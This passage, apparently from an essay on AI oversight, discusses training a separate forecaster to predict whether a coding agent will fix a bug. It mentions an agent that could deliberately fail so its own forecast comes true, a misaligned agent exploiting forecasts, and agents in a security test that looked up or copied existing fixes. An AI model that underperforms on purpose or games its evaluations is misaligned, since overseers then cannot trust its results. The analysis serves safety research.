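A separate forecaster, trained on the agent's record, avoids some of these problems. It doesn't do the work, so it can't make its forecast come true by failing, and it gains nothing if the agent is given the task. It may also lose little accuracy, since Xiao and colleagues found that one forecaster trained on several models' answers did at least as well as forecasters trained on a single model's. Asking another company's model to make the forecast is not enough, since Gemini was overconfident about GPT's patches too in the side test by Kaddour and colleagues.

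A separate forecaster would also help a misaligned agent less. If the developer runs it without showing the agent its forecasts, people get a warning of failure while the agent learns nothing new about its chances. This setup wouldn't stop an attacker who can collect graded attempts and train their own forecaster.

The forecasts can only be as good as the record of past successes and failures used for training. In the security test that Help Net Security describes, one agent found the official fix on the web within its first four tool calls, and another copied a related fix almost line for line from the project's history. A forecaster trained on these successes would overestimate the chances of an agent that had to find the answer itself. The grading also counted one correct patch as a failure because the agent's own test conflicted with the maintainers' test. Telling the agents how to build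 and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points, so a record collected with one set of instructions may be wrong by that much for another.

The record also becomes less complete once people start to rely on the forecasts. If users never assign tasks with forecasts below 50%, nobody finds out whether the agent could have done them. A new version of the agent might succeed at 80% of these tasks, but the forecaster would keep giving them a low chance because there would be no new results to train it on. The agent therefore has to attempt a few tasks that it seems likely to fail. The random thresholds described above would produce such attempts, and users could limit them to tasks where failure would do little harm.
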